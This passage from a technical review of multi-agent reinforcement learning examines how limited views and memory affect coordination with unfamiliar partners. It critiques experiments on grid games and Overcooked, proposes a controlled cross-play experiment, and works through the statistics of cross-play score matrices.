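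One reason is that the method uses only the starting state. The agents' starting positions explain 7.0% of the variation in reward in Simple Spread with two agents, but only 0.4% in Knight Wizard Zombies. Most failures in Knight Wizard Zombies also involved no large disagreement at any point in the episode (63% with separate networks and 85% with a shared one).

Checking throughout the episode would catch more failures in some games. In Simple Spread with separate networks, 22% of failures had a large disagreement at the start, and another 59% developed one later. But many successful episodes also crossed the threshold, so only about 12% of flagged episodes would be failures, compared with 6% of all episodes.

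The method also depends on good value estimates. In Simple Spread, with a shared network and partly trained policies, random testing with the value check found failures less often than plain random testing. The method can't be used directly with the PPO agents used in most of the Overcooked experiments, because PPO doesn't estimate a separate value for each action.

A low reward does not necessarily mean that coordination failed. In Simple Spread with separate networks, agents collided in 48% of the failed episodes, compared with 22% of the others, so about half of the failures involved no collision. The reward alone can't show whether the two agents made incompatible choices or one played badly.

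Gross and colleagues tested teams whose members had trained together. The check could miss the most important failures when partners come from different training runs. Suppose an agent that always goes left meets one that always goes right in the two-door game. Each has learned to predict a reward of 1, so D = 0, but together they earn nothing. Similarly, two cooks with opposite onion codes could both predict a full score but repeatedly deliver the wrong soup.

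Hidden information can cause the opposite error. If one cook sees a finished soup and the other doesn't, they should expect different returns even if they work together perfectly. In partially observable games, a difference between agents' value estimates may therefore reflect what each agent can see. Agents with incompatible conventions, meanwhile, may expect the same reward and then fail to get it.

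## Experiments that change only what the agents can see

OvercookedV2 limits the cooks' view but also gives one of them a private recipe, while in Laser Tag the agents saw a smaller share of the map only because the map was larger. To isolate the effect of a limited view, researchers have to keep the map, the rules and the learning method the same and vary only what the agents see or remember. Two recent studies come close to this on small grids, and both measure team return, the score of agents that trained together. They can show whether hidden information makes a task harder, but not whether it makes agents more dependent on familiar partners.

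No published experiment seems to have measured cross-play scores at several view radii on one map. Yang and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the failures caused by a limited viewpoint "remain underexplored".

### Two agents and two goals

In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) trained two agents to occupy two goals on a six-by-six grid. Agents and goals start in random cells, and an episode ends when the agents stand on different goals or after 200 steps. With a full view, each agent observes the positions of its partner and both goals. With a limited view, it observes its own position and the position of anything within three cells. In both cases, it receives its last four observations and can send its partner one bit per step.

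| View | Success rate with messages | Success rate with every message set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| Three cells | 31.89% | 30.26% |

The limited view lowers the success rate by almost 60 percentage points, but a lack of available information can't explain most of the drop. If agents see three cells in every direction, including diagonally, the whole grid is visible from any of the four central cells, and an agent anywhere on the grid can reach one of those cells within four steps.

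Two agents moving at random have 36 × 36 = 1,296 possible joint positions, and in two of them they stand on different goals. Over 200 steps, they would average 0.31 successful steps, so they would succeed in at most about 31% of episodes. The trained agents with a limited view succeeded at about this maximum rate, which suggests that they had learned very little.

Messages added 0.8 points when agents had a full view and 1.6 when their view was limited. Hill and colleagues take this as evidence that communication becomes more valuable when agents see less. But the effect is small in both cases, and the researchers removed the messages only after training, so the test measures how much these agents relied on messages, not how well a team could learn to do without them.

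On larger grids of 10-by-10 and 15-by-15 cells, with a range of two cells, teams without messages never succeeded. With one-bit messages, they succeeded in 30.8% of episodes on the 10-by-10 grid and 12.2% on the 15-by-15 grid. When agents instead sent a longer summary of their next three planned moves, those rates rose to 99.9% and 96.5%.

Hill and colleagues conclude from the zeros that the task requires communication. However, even random wandering would succeed in up to 4% of episodes on the 10-by-10 grid, so training probably failed. A team with enough memory could solve the task without communicating. An agent can see the whole grid by walking at most 19 steps, and the agents could then divide the goals by a fixed rule, such as "agent 1 takes the goal nearer the top". This rule is a convention, and agents from another run might instead divide the goals by which is farther left. Only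 a cross-play test would reveal the difference.

### Memory at a narrow passage

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, varied the agents' memory instead of what they could see. Their three-by-three grid has two walls and seven open cells. Two agents start in the top-left and bottom-left corners and must pass through the centre cell to reach a common goal. An agent receives 10 points for arriving, and before that it loses 1 point per step, or 5 if it shares a cell with the other agent. An episode lasts ten steps.

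Neither agent sees the other. At each step, an agent receives a reading of its own position, which is the true cell half the time and a random open cell otherwise. Because the random cell can also be the true one, a single reading is correct four times in seven. Each agent acts on its last m readings and the actions it took between them.

| Readings remembered (m) | Return, summed over both agents |
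|---|---|
| 1 | about −19 |
| 2 | about 5.15 |
| 3 | about 5.32 |

These are averages over eight training runs. Two agents that stood still for the whole episode would score −20, so agents with a single reading achieved almost nothing. A second reading solved most of the problem, and a third added little.

Here too, the agents had enough information to do much better. They always start in the same cells, and in the formal model their policies can depend on the step number. Each agent could therefore ignore its readings and follow a fixed list of at most four moves, with one agent waiting a step to let the other pass. The game replaces one action in ten with a random one (sometimes the same one), so an intended action goes through 92% of the time. All five actions would go as planned in about two thirds of episodes (0.92⁵ = 0.66), which is enough for a return far above −19. The learning method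 treats the last m readings as the whole state, which is a poor approximation when there is only one noisy reading. The result shows how memory affects this method, not necessarily how it would affect the best possible agent.

More memory could also raise the team return without helping agents coordinate with new partners. One agent has to cross the centre first, and if agents in separate runs learn different orders, an agent that remembers its own position still won't know which order a new partner expects. The eight runs would have provided 56 ordered cross-play pairings to test this with little extra computation, since all the training finished within about an hour on an ordinary processor.

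### Games with an adjustable view

Researchers can run the missing test in an existing game such as Laser Tag. The game's entry in the OpenSpiel library's catalogue lists no setting for view size, but a researcher can blank out part of an observation before passing it to the agent.

Gessler and colleagues made the view radius in OvercookedV2 adjustable. But in a kitchen with two recipes, a smaller radius can hide the order as well as the partner and the pots. A kitchen with one recipe avoids this problem.

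*POSGGym*, a newer library by Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues, provides 14 games, seven of them on grids, and a collection of hand-written and trained policies that can serve as partners. In some of the games, researchers can set how far agents see. In *Pursuit Evasion*, for example, they can limit the number of cells an agent sees in front of it.

A setting that controls what agents see can also change the task. In POSGGym's *Predator Prey*, two hunters on a 10-by-10 grid catch prey by standing next to it at the same time. By default, the hunters see two cells in each direction. The setting for this range also controls how close a hunter can come before the prey runs away, so increasing it makes the prey flee sooner.

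A wider view may change the partners' behavior too. POSGGym's *Predator Prey* policies include three hand-written partners that work with any setting, but they choose their moves from what they observe. A cleaner method is to set the viewing distance to four cells in every condition, which gives a view of 81 cells, and blank out all but the central 25 for the learning agent in the limited condition. The prey and the partner then follow the same rules in both conditions.

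### Known and unknown partners

Schwartz and colleagues used their library to test how well agents cope with new partners in five grid games, one of them played from both sides. For each game, they divided 10 to 12 partner policies into two groups. They let each method train or plan with one group, then tested it with partners from the same group or from the other.

Some methods were planners, which simulate possible futures for up to 20 seconds before every move. A planner keeps a belief, which is a set of probabilities for what it can't observe: the state of the game, its partner's policy and what that partner has seen. The researchers also used PPO to train a best response, a policy that does as well as possible with the known group, and combined this policy with a planner.

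On average, the trained best response did better than every pure planner, with both known and unknown partners. The combined method did best with known partners when it had enough planning time, but with unknown partners it did worse than the best response alone in four of the six tasks. Every method that used a known group scored lower when paired with the other group.

Much of the planners' trouble came from their beliefs. They had a perfect model of the game, but they were usually worse at estimating its hidden state with unknown partners. For example, a hunter that expects its partner to head for the nearest prey will look for the partner near that prey after losing sight of it. If the partner is instead exploring the map in a spiral, the hunter will be wrong about both the partner's location and its next move. Hidden information can make an unfamiliar partner more of a problem because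 an agent uses its expectations about the partner to fill in what it can't see.

The experiments also include examples of the two main confounds. In the driving game, the trained policy crashed in 4.14% of episodes even with known partners, compared with 0.12% for the best planner. Schwartz and colleagues think the crashes probably happened in situations that were rare in training, which a planner can work through when it meets them. In the foraging game, an episode could begin in any of about five million states that looked the same to the agent, while the planners could represent at most 2,320 of them. The combined method gave the true state a probability below 0.04 throughout. More planning time made it play worse even with known partners, so the problem was poor computation rather than an incompatible partner.

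Schwartz and colleagues did not compare different views of the same game, so these results don't show how much a limited view contributes to the drop with unknown partners. They trained each best response five times but never paired agents from different runs, so the results aren't cross-play scores either.

### A controlled comparison

Counter Circuit, the largest of the original Overcooked kitchens, would be a good map for the missing experiment. Its full-view cross-play gap is large, the cooks share one loop, and a radius of two cells hides much of the room. The researchers would use one recipe and random starting positions, and vary three things separately:

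- The partner is visible anywhere in the kitchen, or only within two cells.
- The pots, counters and loose objects are visible anywhere, or only within two cells.
- The network keeps its internal state from one step to the next, or the researchers reset it at every step.

This gives eight conditions. All of them can use the same network and input size, as long as the program marks hidden cells as "hidden" and not as "empty". The researchers should hide the cells during training as well as in the test. If they hid cells only at test time, agents trained with a full view would face inputs they had never seen, and their scores might drop for that reason alone.

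Testing all four combinations of the two visibility settings is important because the kitchen can still show a cook what its unseen partner has done, for example when an onion appears in a pot.

A second group of agents in each condition would train with state augmentation, to control for unfamiliar situations. The stored situations should come from games among the standard agents, whom the augmented agents never meet in the test. Each stored situation should also include the observations from the preceding steps, so that an agent with memory can process them first and start with a suitable internal state.

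With ten runs per group, the experiment needs 160 training runs. At 30 million steps each, they total 4.8 billion steps, compared with the 3 billion that Jha and colleagues used to train agents on random kitchens.

Agents with a limited view may learn more slowly, so they may be less skilled than full-view agents after the same amount of training. Researchers should therefore save copies of the agents at regular intervals, so that they can compare limited-view agents with earlier copies of full-view agents that had the same self-play score.

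Training best responses is another way to check for weak agents. For each trained agent, the researchers freeze its policy and train a new partner for it under the same view. If the new pair does well, the view is sufficient for working with that agent. They can then train another policy with a mixture of five of the frozen agents and test it with the other five. This policy isn't told which partner it has, so it must work out the partner's habits from what it sees. A large difference in performance between the two kinds of best response would mean that agents need to know something about their partner that they can't find out in time.

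### Ten runs and 90 pairings

Ten training runs give 90 ordered cross-play pairings, but the pairings are not independent. Each run takes part in 18 of them, so a single unusual run affects a fifth of the results. Playing more episodes per pairing makes each pairing's result more precise but doesn't add any runs.

Suppose the score of the first player from run i with the second player from run j is

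m + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where m is the overall mean, aᵢ and bⱼ are the players' individual effects, and eᵢⱼ is specific to the pair. If the effects are independent between runs, the variance of the cross-play score O is

Var(O) = Var(aᵢ + bᵢ) / 10 + Var(e) / 90.

Suppose the entries have a standard deviation of 60, and half of their variance of 3,600 comes from the individual players. If the two players from the same run are unrelated, the standard error of O is √(1,800/10 + 1,800/90) = 14.1. Treating the 90 entries as independent would give 60/√90 = 6.3, less than half as much. If one network plays both roles and performs equally well in each, the standard error rises from 14.1 to 19.5.

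One solution is to resample whole runs. The researcher draws ten runs at random with replacement, builds a new matrix from their rows and columns, and recalculates the scores. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. When a run is drawn more than once, the new matrix pairs it with itself, which puts self-play scores among the cross-play entries. The calculation must leave these scores out. They fill nine of the 90 cross-play entries on average, so with a self-play score of 200 and a cross-play score of 100, including them would raise the average cross-play score to 110.

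With few runs, a simpler method is to leave out one run at a time. If R₋ᵢ is the proportional loss without run i, and R̄ is the mean of these values, the standard error is

SE = √[ (n − 1)/n × Σ (R₋ᵢ − R̄)² ].

For the two published Laser Tag matrices, this gives a loss of 0.34 ± 0.07 on small2 and 0.72 ± 0.13 on small4. On small4, treating the 20 cross-play entries as independent would give an error of only 0.06. On small2, the two methods agree because run 3 produced an unusually good first player and an unusually bad second player, whose effects largely cancel out. The difference between the maps is about 2.6 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence of a real difference, although five runs are too few to estimate the error precisely.

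### When the gap and the ratio disagree

A smaller view can reduce the cross-play gap and increase the proportional loss at the same time. Here is an example with invented scores:

| | Full view | Radius of two cells |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play score | 200 | 100 |
| Cross-play score | 120 | 50 |
| Cross-play gap | 80 | 50 |
| Proportional loss | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Miscoordination became less severe when measured by the gap but more severe when measured by the ratio. With these full-view scores and a limited-view self-play score of 100, the two measures disagree whenever the limited-view cross-play score is between 20 and 60.

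The saved copies can help settle this. Suppose full-view agents from earlier in training also score 100 in self-play. If they score 85 with new partners, the limited-view agents, which score 50, lose much more at the same level of skill. If the earlier full-view agents also score 50, weak play is enough to explain the higher ratio.

### Which results would support which explanation

| Explanation for a lower cross-play score | Results that would support it |
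|---|---|
| Agents lack information about their partner | Hiding only the partner lowers the cross-play score much more than the self-play score |
| Agents spend longer searching for things | Hiding only the kitchen lowers the self-play, cross-play and best-response scores by similar proportions |
| Agents forget what they have seen | Memory recovers much of the loss with a limited view, but makes little difference with a full view |
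| Agents meet unfamiliar situations | State augmentation removes most of the additional gap that appears with a limited view |
| Agents have not learned the task well | The additional gap disappears when the researchers compare agents with equal self-play scores, and new partners trained for the same agents score much higher than those agents' own teams |
| Agents follow incompatible conventions | State augmentation changes little, and the runs fall into groups that work well internally but badly with each other |

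Several of these explanations could be true at once. The clearest evidence that hidden information itself makes miscoordination worse would come from comparing a best response trained for a single partner with one trained for a mixture of partners. With a full view, the mixture-trained policy would do almost as well as the single-partner policy, because it could watch a new partner and adapt. With a limited view, the single-partner policy would still do well, but the mixture-trained policy would not. This would suggest that the agents were skilled enough and could see enough to coordinate with a familiar partner, but could not see enough to recognise what an unfamiliar one was doing.

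A smaller view could also improve play with new partners, as hiding the agents' exact positions may have done in Demo Cook Simple, so the researchers should test for a change in either direction.
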